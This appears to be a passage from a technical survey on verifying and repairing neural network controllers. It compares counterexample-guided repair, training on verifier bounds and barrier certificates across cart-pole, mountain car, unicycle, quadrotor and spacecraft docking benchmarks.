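The cart-pole figures are averages over 48 repairs. Starting from counterexamples mainly sped up progress, achieving in two rounds what took the control ten. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of 48 paired comparisons and behind in five.

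No tree passed verification for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 repairs and 26 of the control's, so the final averages are lower bounds and most of the final comparisons are undecided. The boxes became too numerous to fit in memory even though these trees have at most 128 leaves and four state variables. Zhu and colleagues' certificates avoid this growth because they cover all later steps at once, but their method works only if it can find a suitable polynomial.

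Some of the counterexamples were also spurious. In 21 tests on trees before repair, König and colleagues divided the part of the start set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each again. In 16 of the tests, every box was verified as safe through the step where the violation had appeared. A more precise check would therefore have extended many of these proofs without changing the tree. König and colleagues argue that spurious counterexamples did little harm, because training on them still helped. But the rise from 63.8 to 92.7 steps may be partly because the repaired trees are easier to verify, not only because they are safer.

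The loss of return is a clearer drawback. Average return fell by 73 points with counterexamples and by 19 in the control. The median with counterexamples was still 492, so most of the drop came from a minority of trees. König and colleagues suggest that return fell because fine-tuning runs stop after 200 steps, whereas return is counted over up to 500. The control had the same limit, however, so this can't explain why VESPA lost more. The unusual start states probably account for much of the difference. Repair accepts a new tree based only on the length of its proof, so adding a minimum return to that test would be sensible.

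### Mountain car: complete proofs

On mountain car, most verification failures occurred because the trees actually missed the goal. Before repair, the verifier proved that, on average, 55.7% of the start intervals reach the goal in time. In a check with coarser intervals, 98.6% of the unproved ones contained a starting point from which a simulated run missed the goal. More precise verification could have removed very few of these failures, so the trees had to change.

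In mountain car, repair improved both safety and performance. The reward is higher when the car reaches the hilltop quickly, so a tree that succeeds from more start positions also earns more reward. In 53 of 60 repairs, the final tree provably reached the goal from every start position. In the other seven, some intervals of start positions remained unproved, but the average share of proved intervals over all 60 repairs was 99.6%.

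The control did almost as well, with 46 complete proofs and an average share of 99.2%. Both methods succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs, VESPA alone in 11, and the control alone in four. If the counterexamples made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The gap was wider after three rounds, when VESPA had 45 proofs and the control had 32. Counterexamples seem to speed up the repair, but further training and a verifier that rejects worse trees achieve most of the final result without them.

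## Unicycles and quadrotors: training on the verifier's bounds

König and colleagues used a verifier to choose where training runs begin and which trees to keep. But a verifier also computes the edges of every reachable box, and those edges depend on the controller's weights. A training method that computes how the edges move when the weights change can use this to shrink the boxes or steer them around an obstacle.

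### Estimating the slope by verifying twice

The simplest approach treats the verifier as a black box. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, add a random perturbation p to the weights θ, subtract the same perturbation from θ, and run the verifier on both controllers. With d for a score of the reachable set, the estimated slope is:

(d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p

The safety score is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set or, if they overlap, minus the size of the overlap. The goal score reverses the signs, so it is the size of the reachable set's overlap with the goal set or, if they don't overlap, minus the squared distance between them. Wang and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set's points would have to move to cover the other set evenly.

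On a cruise control task, a linear controller with two weights needed about 60 updates before the verifier proved that the car keeps its distance and reaches its goal. DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method, took about 13,600 iterations to train a small network, which succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs but did not pass verification. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because each update of the linear controller requires at least two runs of the verifier.

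These runs take a long time with neural networks. For an oscillator with two state variables, Wang and colleagues trained a network with only nine parameters. Training with the Wasserstein distance took about 55 updates of 86 s each, or 79 minutes. With tighter bounds, each update took 115 s, but 40 were enough, so the total time was about the same.

The goal score is positive whenever the reachable set touches the goal, which doesn't prove that every run reaches it. After training, the method therefore divides the start set into pieces and keeps those from which the verifier can prove success. For the oscillator controller trained with the distance scores, these pieces made up 60% of the start set, although all 500 simulated runs had succeeded. For the controller trained with the Wasserstein distance, the verifier proved success from the whole start set.

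Very loose bounds can stop the training. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for 75 steps of the cruise control task, the over-approximation became so large that changing the weights could leave the computed set unchanged, which made the estimated slope zero. They solved this by using a network for the first few steps, to avoid the unsafe set, and a linear controller for the rest.

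### Gradients of the bounds themselves

If a training method can differentiate the verifier's calculation, it doesn't need perturbations. Bound propagation consists mostly of additions, multiplications and choices of the larger or smaller of two numbers, much like the network's calculation. It has a derivative everywhere except where one of these choices switches. The software that trains networks can therefore compute how a bound changes with each weight in a single backward pass.

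The bounds must also preserve the dependence between state and action, or the gradient can make the controller worse. In the one-number system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), let the controller now be u = −kx, with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence, so for k = 0.5 it gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state instead of the true range, [−0.5, 0.5].

Suppose the training loss is the upper end of the computed interval. The table shows how it depends on k.

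| k | True upper end | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With interval arithmetic, the loss is 1 + k for any k ≥ 0. A gradient step from k = 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.4 but raises the true upper end from 0.5 to 0.6. Training keeps reducing k until it reaches 0, when the controller does nothing.

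Linear bounds keep the action as a function of x, so the next state is x − kx = (1 − k)x and its upper bound is |1 − k|. Gradient descent now raises k towards 1, where the controller brings every state to zero in one step.

For a neural network, linear bounds are no longer exact, because each ReLU neuron whose input can be either negative or positive must be approximated. If the input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the neuron's output lies below the line u(x − l)/(u − l) and above any line αx with α between 0 and 1. CROWN, a widely used bound propagation method, propagates these linear bounds backwards from the network's output to its input. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation.

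### A unicycle trained without a reward

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train a controller entirely on these boxes, without any reward from simulated runs. Starting from random weights, each round of training works as follows:

1. Use CROWN to compute a box of reachable states for each time step, starting each calculation from the previous box.
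2. Calculate a loss from the boxes.
3. Change the weights by one gradient step.

The loss is a weighted sum of several terms. The goal term adds up the distances from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal. An overlap term measures how much of each box lies in the goal or in an obstacle. The volume term adds up the sizes of the boxes, and an invariance term measures how much their edges move between consecutive steps late in the run. (In one experiment, the printed weights would reward overlap with obstacles and penalize overlap with the goal, presumably by mistake.)

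The overlap term can't guide training by itself. If a box doesn't touch the goal, the overlap is zero and stays zero when the box moves slightly, so the goal term has to pull the box closer. If a loose box contains a whole obstacle, the overlap equals the obstacle's size, and moving the box slightly doesn't change it either. The volume term still has a gradient in that case, so it can shrink the box.

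The first test uses a unicycle model, a point that moves in a plane and has a heading. The controller sets its speed and turning rate. From a small box around (0, 1), it must reach a goal around (7, 7) while avoiding two obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues compared three controllers:

- A network trained with Wang and colleagues' numerical gradients was sensitive to the start state and performed poorly.
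- A linear controller (with a constant term) trained on the CROWN bounds reached the goal, and its simulated runs avoided the obstacles, but its computed boxes hit one of them.
- A network with three hidden layers trained on the CROWN bounds reached the goal in 24 steps, and all its boxes avoided the obstacles.

The number of weights alone doesn't seem to explain why the numerical gradients failed. The network has about 1,170 parameters, compared with nine in Wang and colleagues' oscillator network, but numerical gradients also performed poorly with a linear controller that has only eight. The losses also differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients. On the oscillator, both methods worked, and training took 44.5 s with the gradients of the bounds and 187.6 s with numerical gradients.

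### Similar behaviour with different bounds

For another unicycle task, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers with different weights on the volume term, 4 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The simulated runs of the two controllers were almost identical, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the first, so a fast verifier could prove far more about it.

Two small networks show how this can happen. Both compute u = −x/2 for x between −1 and 1:

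- Network A: u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)
- Network B: u = 1 − ½·ReLU(x + 2)

In network B, the neuron's input is always positive, so it never switches and linear bounds are exact. In network A, both neurons switch at zero. Suppose the verifier bounds ReLU(x) between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + ½, and treats ReLU(−x) the same way. Its bounds on the action are then −x/2 ± ¼, so the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75] instead of [−0.5, 0.5]. The error is proportional to the width of the interval, and after ten steps the computed interval is about 58 times as wide as the true one.

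A more thorough verifier could find better lines for network A and get the exact answer, but the search takes more computation. Training with a volume term instead favours networks like B, for which a simple verifier is enough. This matters when the verifier has to run while the vehicle is moving, as Chaudhury and colleagues intend.

### Staying near the goal, and a simple quadrotor

A proof for 24 steps doesn't cover later steps. The invariance term is meant to make the boxes stop moving, so that one of them fits inside the box before it. In a test with a larger start set, the 23rd box lay inside the 22nd, which proves that the unicycle can never leave the 22nd box once it is there.

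This box is much larger than the goal, which is a square with sides of length 1 around (12, 0). The box extends from 8.4 to 13.9 in one direction and from −0.55 to 0.46 in the other. The proof therefore shows that the unicycle stays in the area and clear of both obstacles forever, but not that it stays in the goal.

Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a network to fly a quadrotor past two obstacles. Over 20 steps of 0.4 s, none of the computed boxes touched an obstacle. The model has six state variables, for position and velocity, and the network sets the accelerations directly. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and the more realistic models with twelve variables include this tilting.

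### Adding a reward and longer horizons

Boxes alone don't tell the controller to drive smoothly or save energy, for example. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore add a loss on the bounds to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a coordinate must avoid the interval [a, b] and its computed range is [l, u], the loss is:

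max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

This loss still has a gradient when the box contains the whole obstacle. With an obstacle at [2, 3] and a box of [1, 4], the loss is 2 × 2 = 4. Shrinking the box to [1, 3.5] lowers the loss to 1.5 × 2 = 3, while the overlap stays at 1.

Training begins with a controller that already works and lengthens the horizon one step at a time. At each stage, the method divides the start set into boxes and trains on those that the verifier can't prove safe for k steps. It also keeps boxes that came close to the unsafe set at earlier stages, because an update that fixes step 30 might break step 10.

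Differentiating through many steps takes a lot of memory, so Wu and colleagues compute the bounds in segments and use the gradient only from the last segment. On a lane-following task with 20 steps, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 185.5 s to 24.8 s. However, the gradient misses how actions in earlier segments affect the violation, and one of those actions may be the one that needs to change. The boxes kept from earlier stages may partly make up for this.

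If one controller can't cover the whole start set, the method stores it for the start states where it passed verification and trains a copy for the others. The method groups the remaining states by the obstacle or limit they violate and repeats the process until every start state has a verified controller. The vehicle selects a controller at the start of a run and uses it throughout.

This also solves the preservation problem that ISAR had with the underwater vehicle. Correcting the controller for one start state can't break it for another, because the old weights remain in use wherever they passed. However, a vehicle has to store several networks and estimate its start state accurately enough to choose the right one.

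Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others that train for safety without a verifier. The table gives the number of steps for which every start state passed verification, and the average reward over ten runs. The best step count and the best reward among the other five may come from different methods.

| Task | Steps verified, best other method | Steps verified, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
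|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D quadrotor | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

In lane following, the reward was 44% lower than with the best other method, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why. The reward combines distance from the lane centre, heading and speed, so we can't tell from it which of them got worse. With every other method, more than 99.9% of start states were already safe in simulation, so Wu and colleagues mostly gained a proof of safety, rather than fewer accidents, in exchange for the lower reward. In the 3D quadrotor task, by contrast, the method with the highest reward was unsafe from nearly 12% of start states over a full run, while Wu and colleagues' controllers had no failures among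 10 million samples.

The verified horizons are short in physical time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 s, so 50 steps cover 1 s and 15 steps cover 0.3 s of a 10 s run. Evidence for the rest of the run comes from simulation. The proofs are also about small neural networks that approximate the vehicles' dynamics, so they apply to the vehicles themselves only as far as these approximations are accurate.

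### Training on sets of possible measurements

All these methods need a model of the vehicle's motion during training, because the verifier computes the reachable sets from it. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by computing bounds only for the networks. They assume that each measurement can be wrong by up to ε and represent all possible measurements as a zonotope. Passing this zonotope through the controller gives a set of possible actions. The simulator then executes the action at the set's centre and returns a reward as usual.

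The method extends DDPG, which also trains a critic, a second network that estimates the return of an action. The critic receives the sets of measurements and actions and outputs a set of estimated returns. With c for the centre of that set, D for its width, y for the target value and η for a chosen weight, the critic's loss is:

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln D

The first term makes the estimate accurate, and the second makes the set narrow. Because of the logarithm, halving the width lowers the loss by the same amount whether the set is wide or narrow. The controller's update similarly moves the centre of the action set towards a higher return and pulls the other actions towards the centre.

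The resulting controllers passed verification with measurement errors up to nine times larger than controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning did. Training on sets also produced the navigation network that CORA verified quickly in the 2026 competition.

Penalizing the width of the action set has a risk similar to that of interval arithmetic in the one-number example. With u = −kx, a measurement error of up to ε spreads the actions over a width of 2kε, which shrinks to zero when k = 0 and the controller ignores its measurements. The return has to counteract this pull toward k = 0, so the weight of the penalty matters. A moderate penalty is useful because a controller with a very large k turns small sensor errors into large changes in action.

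### Faster reachability on graphics processors

Training on bounds repeats the reachability analysis thousands of times, so the speed of the analysis limits which systems can be trained. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) introduces DiffReach, which runs many analyses in parallel on a graphics processor. DiffReach represents the reachable set as a simple formula plus an error interval, and uses CROWN to bound the networks' outputs. It carries the formula from one step to the next, which preserves dependencies that separate boxes would lose.

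Shen and Chou first compared DiffReach with CROWN applied jointly to all ten steps of a network that models a system's motion. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, and its sets were only slightly larger. For a quadrotor in continuous time, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its intervals grew without limit in up to 95% of cases.

The largest test had six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. Computing 100 steps took 0.20 s, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor. In the position coordinates, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 samples. Since sampling can miss extreme states, the true excess is probably smaller. For a robot arm with ten joints, the computed range of the tip was almost twice as wide as the sampled range in one direction. Dividing the start set into 512 pieces reduced this to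 about 1.4 times.

Shen and Chou add the logarithm of the total width of the reachable sets to the usual training loss. They begin with short horizons, because the sets can otherwise become so large early on that training is unstable. Networks trained this way had much tighter reachable sets than normally trained networks and performed only slightly worse.

Long runs remain difficult. When the horizon was five times as long as in the main tests, 42% of the reachable sets for the quadrotor's controller became infinitely large at some point. Splitting the start set into eight pieces lowered this to 24%.

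Shen and Chou also used DiffReach in a planner for a Kuka robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object across a table. The planner penalizes action sequences with large or unsafe reachable sets. It updated its plan about ten times a second, which shows that the analysis is fast enough for some real robots. However, they report no success rate for the real arm, and the guarantee applies to a learned model of the object's motion.

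### Bounds or counterexample points

Li and colleagues argue that training on bounds produces controllers that are easier to verify than those from a counterexample-guided loop. The two networks for u = −x/2 show why this is plausible. Suppose the next state must stay between −0.6 and 0.6. Network A meets this requirement, so it has no counterexamples and a loss based on them is zero. But the simple verifier can't prove that the network meets the requirement, because it computes a bound of 0.75. A loss based on that bound is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, so training can continue until the proof succeeds.

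Bounds also cover the states between samples, and nobody has to decide how many points to add in each round. But they can be too loose to be useful over a large region. Li and colleagues therefore divide the region into boxes, average the loss over them, and split any box on which training makes no progress. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

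That is one result on one system, and Li and colleagues belong to the group that developed the verifier. They were also discussing training a controller together with a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, so the factor of five may not apply to reachable sets. Wu and colleagues' much longer horizons don't settle the question, because none of the methods they compared used a verifier's counterexamples. Chaudhury and colleagues' two unicycle controllers differed only in the weight of the volume term, so they are a cleaner test of whether a bound-based loss tightens the bounds, but neither was trained on counterexamples.

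A loss on the bounds doesn't guarantee safety. It is one term in a sum, so training may result in a small overlap with an obstacle if that shortens the route to the goal. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers may fail the specification for this reason. In Wu and colleagues' 3D quadrotor task, a single trained controller passed verification on only 74.7% of the start set, and the method needed additional controllers for the rest. As in a counterexample-guided loop, only the final verification provides a proof.

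Bounds can also lead training away from good controllers. If the bounds are loose for sharp turns or hard braking, the loss penalizes these actions even where they are safe and useful. The lower reward in lane following may be an example, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this. One could lower the weight of the bound loss once verification succeeds, or reject updates that reduce the return too much.

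Li and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of training by keeping a loss on counterexamples alongside the loss on the bounds. A counterexample confirmed in simulation identifies a real fault, however loose the bounds are. The loss on the bounds still provides a gradient when the search finds no more violations but the proof fails.

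## Spacecraft docking: training a controller with a barrier certificate

Wu and colleagues' proofs for the planar quadrotor cover only one second of flight. A barrier certificate, like those that Zhu and colleagues found for cart-pole, can prove safety for unlimited time without computing reachable sets. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and the verifier only has to check how that number changes over a single step.

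### Three conditions

For a controller π and dynamics f, B is a barrier certificate if some constant λ between 0 and 1 satisfies all of the following:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every start state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe

Every run begins in a state x where B(x) ≤ 0. Then λB(x) ≤ 0 too, so the third condition keeps B at or below zero in the next state and in every state after that. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the run never reaches one. This argument uses the third condition only where B(x) ≤ 0, and many methods check it only there. The states where B(x) ≤ 0 form the certified set, and the proof covers every run that begins in it.

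Suppose the state is a single number, runs start between −0.8 and 0.8, and states beyond 1.5 in either direction are unsafe. Let B(x) = x² − 1 and λ = 0.5. The highest value on the start set is 0.64 − 1 = −0.36, and every unsafe state has a value above 1.25, so the first two conditions hold. For the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), the third condition is:

0.25x² − 1 ≤ 0.5x² − 0.5

This is true for every x, so the system is safe forever from any start between −1 and 1.

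The loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) fails the certificate's condition at x = 0.8. The next state is 0.96, where B is about −0.08, but the condition requires B to be at most 0.5 × (−0.36) = −0.18. The state 0.96 is still in the certified set, and the run becomes unsafe three steps later, when it reaches 1.66 after passing through 1.15 and 1.38. Checking the condition at 0.8 therefore detects the problem four steps before the run becomes unsafe, much as checking against a losing set would.

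If B and the controller are both neural networks, the point x = 0.8 becomes a training example for both. Its loss is the amount by which it breaks the condition, about 0.10, and gradient descent can reduce this loss by changing the controller's action or by reshaping B. Reshaping B alone would not be enough here, because with the current controller every start except zero eventually leads to an unsafe state. If training lowers the factor from 1.2 to 1.13, the condition holds at x = 0.8 but fails at x = 1, where the next value of B is 0.28. The verifier can return that point in the next round, and training continues until the factor is at most 1.

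### When some safe action is enough

A control barrier function has a weaker third condition. In each state of the certified set, at least one available action must keep the next value of B at or below λB(x), but the controller doesn't have to choose such an action.

Suppose x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the controller always outputs u = 0. B is not a barrier certificate for this loop. But if the available actions range from −0.5 to 0.5, B is a control barrier function, because u = −0.2x keeps the state unchanged. If actions are limited to ±0.1, B is not a control barrier function, because the best available action at x = 1 leads to 1.1, which is outside the certified set.

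A control barrier function therefore shows what the vehicle can do, not what a particular network does. To use one for safety, engineers usually add a filter that replaces each proposed action with the closest one that meets the condition. This is a form of shielding. To repair the network itself, we need a barrier certificate for the closed loop. (Much of the literature reverses the signs, so that positive values are safe.)

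### Training two networks for docking

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train a controller and a certificate together for the two-dimensional docking task on which ReachECO repaired lookup-table controllers. The spacecraft must again obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches the dock. It has a mass of 12 kg and its thrusters provide up to 1 newton along each axis, so its acceleration is at most 0.083 m/s² per axis.

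They first trained networks of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs with each. The spacecraft started each run at rest, up to 10 m away along each axis.

| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Safe runs | Runs that docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8 and 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16 and 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32 and 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
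| 64 and 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 200 and 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Almost every network learned to dock, but safety varied widely, and larger networks were not consistently safer. For the verified version, Mandal and colleagues chose a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30.

The certificate V proves that the spacecraft stays safe and eventually reaches the goal. V must be at most 1 on start states and at least 1.00001 on unsafe states. Wherever V is at most 1 and the spacecraft is outside the goal, V must fall by at least 0.0000001 per step. Subtracting 1 from V gives a function that meets the three barrier conditions until the spacecraft reaches the goal. V also has a lowest possible value, so it can't keep falling by that amount forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal.

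The proof guarantees that the spacecraft will eventually dock, but it gives no useful deadline. If V could fall as far as −10, for example, the certificate would allow up to 110 million steps, whereas the simulated networks usually needed fewer than 100.

The loss has two parts, which stand for the start condition and the decrease condition. With x′ for the next state, they are:

- the average of max(0, V(x) − 1 + δ₁) over sampled start states
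- 10 times the average of max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + ε + δ₂) over sampled states where V(x) ≤ 1, excluding goal and unsafe states

Here ε is the required decrease, and δ₁ and δ₂ are safety margins of about 0.0001. The decrease condition has more weight because it is much harder to satisfy. The loss contains neither the original docking reward nor a penalty for departing from the first controller. Repairing a controller with this loss therefore preserves only the behaviour the certificate requires, and may change how much fuel the spacecraft uses.

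Training continues until the loss is zero on every sample. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier for neural networks, then searches for a state that breaks any of the conditions. If it finds one, the method samples several points nearby, adds them to the training data and continues training at a lower learning rate. Using several points makes the networks less likely to fit one counterexample but fail close to it. The loop ends when Marabou proves all the conditions or after 12 hours.

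### Filters and chains of certificates

The neural network doesn't have to learn the whole certificate, because simple formulas can describe the goal and the unsafe set. In a method they call filtering, Mandal and colleagues fix V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, and use the network only for the remaining states. Filtering makes the unsafe condition hold automatically, so the network doesn't have to learn it and the verifier doesn't have to check it. The verifier must still check that no step from the certified set leads into an unsafe state.

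Both conditions use linear inequalities. The goal is a square 0.7 m wide that fits inside the original circular docking zone, and a linear over-approximation replaces the curved speed limit.

Mandal and colleagues compared certificates with and without the filter on start squares reaching 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m from the centre in each direction, running five trials of each method per square. The spacecraft was allowed to go at most 1 m beyond the start square. Without the filter, only one of the 25 trials succeeded, at 1 m. With the filter, all five trials succeeded at 2 m, two of five at 3 m, and none at 4 or 5 m.

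To cover larger areas, the method trains a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. Suppose one controller can dock the spacecraft from anywhere within 3 m. A second controller, for starts within 5 m, then only has to bring the spacecraft into the first controller's certified set, which is a much larger target than the dock. The spacecraft switches controllers when it arrives there and continues down the chain.

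| Start square reaches | Controllers in the chain | Successful trials, last controller | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 3 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 hours |
| 5 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 3.0 hours |
| 7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 hours |
| 9 m | 4 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 hours |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

The fastest chain for 11 m took 5.7 hours. It covers a start area more than 13 times as large as the best single controller's.

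The success rates apply only to the last controller in each chain. The 11 m chain begins with the single controller for 3 m, which failed in three of its five trials. The times are also somewhat optimistic, because they count only the fastest trial for each earlier controller. Another chain, covering 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 m, is better evidence that the method is reliable, because all five trials succeeded at every stage. It took 6.5 hours on average.

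The earlier proofs remain valid when a new controller is added to the chain, as with Wu and colleagues' stored controllers. But the spacecraft has to store the certificates as well as the controllers, because it needs them to decide when to switch controllers.

A companion paper by the same group, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), describes two other approaches to docking. The first, k-induction, proves a property by reasoning about k consecutive steps. Combined with training designed for verification, it could prove that the spacecraft would arrive. The second, reachability analysis, did not provide any formal guarantee. That result predates ReachECO, so it reflects the tools and networks of the time rather than a basic limit.

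### Verifying without the learned policy

Mandal and colleagues verify both networks together. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels also train a neural controller, but they use it only to help find B, then discard it.

The verifier divides the state space into boxes. For each box, it finds the best action at the centre and checks whether that action works throughout the box. If it does, the box passes. If no action works at the centre, and the centre lies in the certified set, the centre is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and checks the smaller boxes. Below a minimum size, it stops splitting and reports a possible counterexample, so it may reject a valid function but never accepts an invalid one.

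Shakhesi and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the learned controller out of verification. The controller would need far more training samples to be correct in every state, although a control barrier function requires only that a safe action exist. Including a complicated network would also slow down verification, and if a proof failed because of an error in the network, the loop would have to retrain even when B was already valid.

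Searching for an action is harder in discrete time. In continuous time, the condition is linear in the action for many vehicles, so the best action lies at a corner of the permitted range, and Li and colleagues check only the corners. In discrete time, B is evaluated at the next state, which can make the condition nonlinear in the action, so Shakhesi and colleagues use a global optimisation method.

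They also allow for disturbances. If a disturbance can move the next state by up to w, and L limits how fast B changes with the state, the third condition becomes:

B(f(x, u)) ≤ λB(x) − Lw

The extra margin ensures that B stays at or below zero after even the largest disturbance.

In both case studies, B is a quadratic polynomial instead of a neural network, to keep the filter fast. The method took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.04. The printed formula describes an ellipse that covers about 35% of the permitted region. Cart-pole took about 12 minutes, and its certified set covers about 63% of the permitted angles and angular velocities.

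Cart-pole has four state variables, but B uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The specification doesn't limit the cart's position, and in this model the cart's position and speed don't affect how the pole moves. The problem is therefore effectively two-dimensional. Because verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on larger systems.

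### Larger networks and larger systems

A certificate can be harder to verify than the controller. In the docking task, the decrease condition contains one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for the current state and one for the next. The total is 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 neurons, three quarters of them in the certificate. Verifying this condition is still much easier than checking 50 steps directly, which would need 50 copies of the controller, or 2,000 neurons.

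In continuous time, the condition depends on how fast B changes along the system's motion, so a verifier must bound the slope of the certificate network as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) computes linear bounds on both and splits any region where the bounds are inconclusive. Its method verified one certificate with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 s, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 s. A certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 s, and dReal timed out on it.

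Vertovec and colleagues' slowest proof took 36 minutes and required checking about 3 million regions, although its certificate also had only two layers of 64 neurons. The time therefore depends heavily on the system as well as the network. Most of the splitting occurred where B or the quantity in the third condition was close to zero, so training with a larger margin could make the proof easier. They did not train controllers with these certificates, which are control barrier functions or certificates for fixed systems.

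Another option is to train on the verifier's bounds, as with reachable sets. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss from bounds on whole sets of states. For the unsafe condition, the loss is zero only if the lower bound on B over the entire unsafe set is positive. The other conditions work similarly, so a total loss of zero proves that they all hold, and no separate verification is needed. The method trains only the certificate and keeps the closed loop fixed, so it could prove that a repaired controller is safe but can't correct an unsafe one.

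The largest systems with verified neural barriers are monotone, meaning that raising any part of the state never lowers any part of the next state. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study such systems in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. In many traffic models, for example, more cars on the road now never means fewer cars later. If the unsafe states are those with too many cars, a verifier can check a whole box of states by testing its most crowded corner, because no other state in the box leads to heavier traffic.

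Under some assumptions about how the state space is divided, the number of simulator queries then grows only linearly with the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Competing methods either failed to find a certificate or ran out of memory.

Docking doesn't have this structure. In its equations of motion, a higher velocity along one axis lowers the later velocity along the other, and moving too fast in any direction is unsafe. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this can make the analysis less precise. Their results therefore don't show that joint training works for vehicles with thousands of state variables.

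*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) models docking itself with 13 state variables instead of four. It uses a model predictive controller to guide the training of a network that identifies the states from which the spacecraft can dock safely. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a learned certificate carries no guarantee until someone verifies it. For large systems, verification often means simulating many runs and deriving a guarantee that holds with high probability, which is weaker than the proof for the four-variable task.

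### Shrinking sets and timid controllers

Training can satisfy the decrease condition by shrinking the certified set. The condition applies only where V is at most 1, so raising V above 1 in a difficult state removes the requirement there. If V were 2 everywhere outside the goal, no state would have to meet the decrease condition. Only the start condition prevents this. Mandal and colleagues found that, in a chain of controllers, the training data must include enough start states from outside the previous controller's certified set. Otherwise the new certificate may assign high values to the states it is meant to cover.

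Shakhesi and colleagues use the loss to enlarge the certified set. Each sampled state inside the set must have an action that meets the condition. The loss penalizes states outside the set where the trained controller's action meets the condition, because those states could probably be added. Another loss term sets a minimum area for the set or requires it to include chosen start states.

We can also enlarge the set after training. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a function V, and the certified region is all states where V is below some level. It then uses bisection to search for the highest level that passes verification. A fast search for counterexamples rejects many levels without running the slower verifier.

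Training can also produce a controller that keeps the spacecraft safe but fails to dock. A plain barrier certificate doesn't require the spacecraft to reach a goal, so a controller that keeps it at a safe starting distance could pass. The smallest docking network behaved much like this, even though it was trained without a certificate. It never broke the speed limit, but docked in only 10% of its runs. Requiring V to fall until the spacecraft docks prevents this, but makes the proof harder. Adding the original reward to the loss would be a simpler way to discourage slow docking, but wouldn't guarantee that the spacecraft docks.

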